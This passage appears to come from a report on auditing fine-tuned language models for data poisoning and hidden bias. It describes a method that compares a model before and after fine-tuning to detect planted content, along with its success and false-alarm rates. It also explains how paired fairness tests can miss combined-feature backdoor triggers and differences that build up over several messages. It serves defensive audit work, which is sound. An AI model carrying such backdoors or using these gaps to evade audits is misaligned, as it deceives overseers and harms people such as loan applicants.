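If the auditor has the model from before fine-tuning, comparing it with the fine-tuned version can show where to look. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea tested this in October 2026, in *Localize-and-Detect*, on models whose poisoning affected a single task. One of these models mentioned Guatemala in 87 percent of its short poems.

The first step compares the original and fine-tuned models on 141 tasks. The original model begins an answer to each prompt, and the auditor measures how much the two models' predictions differ for each next word. In the second step, each model writes 90 answers to each of the three tasks with the largest differences. A program then searches for words or phrases that appear repeatedly in the fine-tuned model's answers but never in the original's. The audit flags the fine-tuned model if such a word or phrase appears in at least 60 percent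 of its answers.

The method identified the right task in 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models and 61 of 108 poisoned Qwen models. Many of the failures were on models where the attack was weak. Among the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content at least 60 percent of the time, it identified the right task in 45.

The method wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, because fine-tuning had made that model repeatedly output "make sure" when summarizing dialogue. Even this low rate could produce more false alarms than correct detections when poisoned models are rare. If 10 of 1,000 released models were poisoned, the method would catch about 5 and wrongly flag about 33 clean ones.

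Narrowing the search to three tasks was essential. When Sun and colleagues skipped this first step and ran the second on all 141 tasks, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models as poisoned. The list of tasks also has to include the poisoned one. When they removed that task, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean.

The second step would probably not detect a model that gives women worse loan decisions, because a "reject" need not contain any unusual phrase. The first step might be easier to adapt. An auditor could rank swaps instead of tasks, by how much more the model's answers changed after fine-tuning for one version of each prompt than for the other. Sun and colleagues tested neither idea, and harmless fine-tuning could also produce such differences.

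### What model tests add to a data audit

A paired test can detect unequal treatment from any source, including ordinary web text and reinforcement learning. It could detect a condition that a data audit would miss, like the one that made a chatbot answer Michael in German. It also measures how large the difference is in practice.

A data audit can greatly reduce the number of prompt pairs needed to test the model. If the bank's auditor has already found suspicious decisions about men and women in the loan data, the tester can begin with one swap and one task, which takes 300 pairs instead of 3 million.

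Conditions that depend on two features together are much harder to find. Suppose the model rejects women only when the request also contains a particular phrase, and that phrase appears in one of every 1,000 test requests. A test of 300 pairs has only about a 26 percent chance of including the phrase. A backdoor like BadFair's can therefore leave ordinary fairness scores almost unchanged.

Testing the combinations quickly becomes impractical. Repeating each of the 200 swaps with every value of the other 19 attributes would take 285 million pairs. If the second feature could be any of 10,000 words, the total would be 30 billion.

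Paired tests also usually cover only the first message of a conversation. Eloundou and colleagues explain that they couldn't replay whole chats under another name, because a different first answer might have led the user to write something else. Their test would therefore not detect a difference that develops over several messages.

The bank is more likely to find a trigger if it builds the pairs from real past requests, with names and other personal details replaced, because these contain the combinations of features that its applicants send. This wouldn't reveal a trigger that never occurs in real requests, but such a trigger couldn't affect applicants until someone inserted it into a request.
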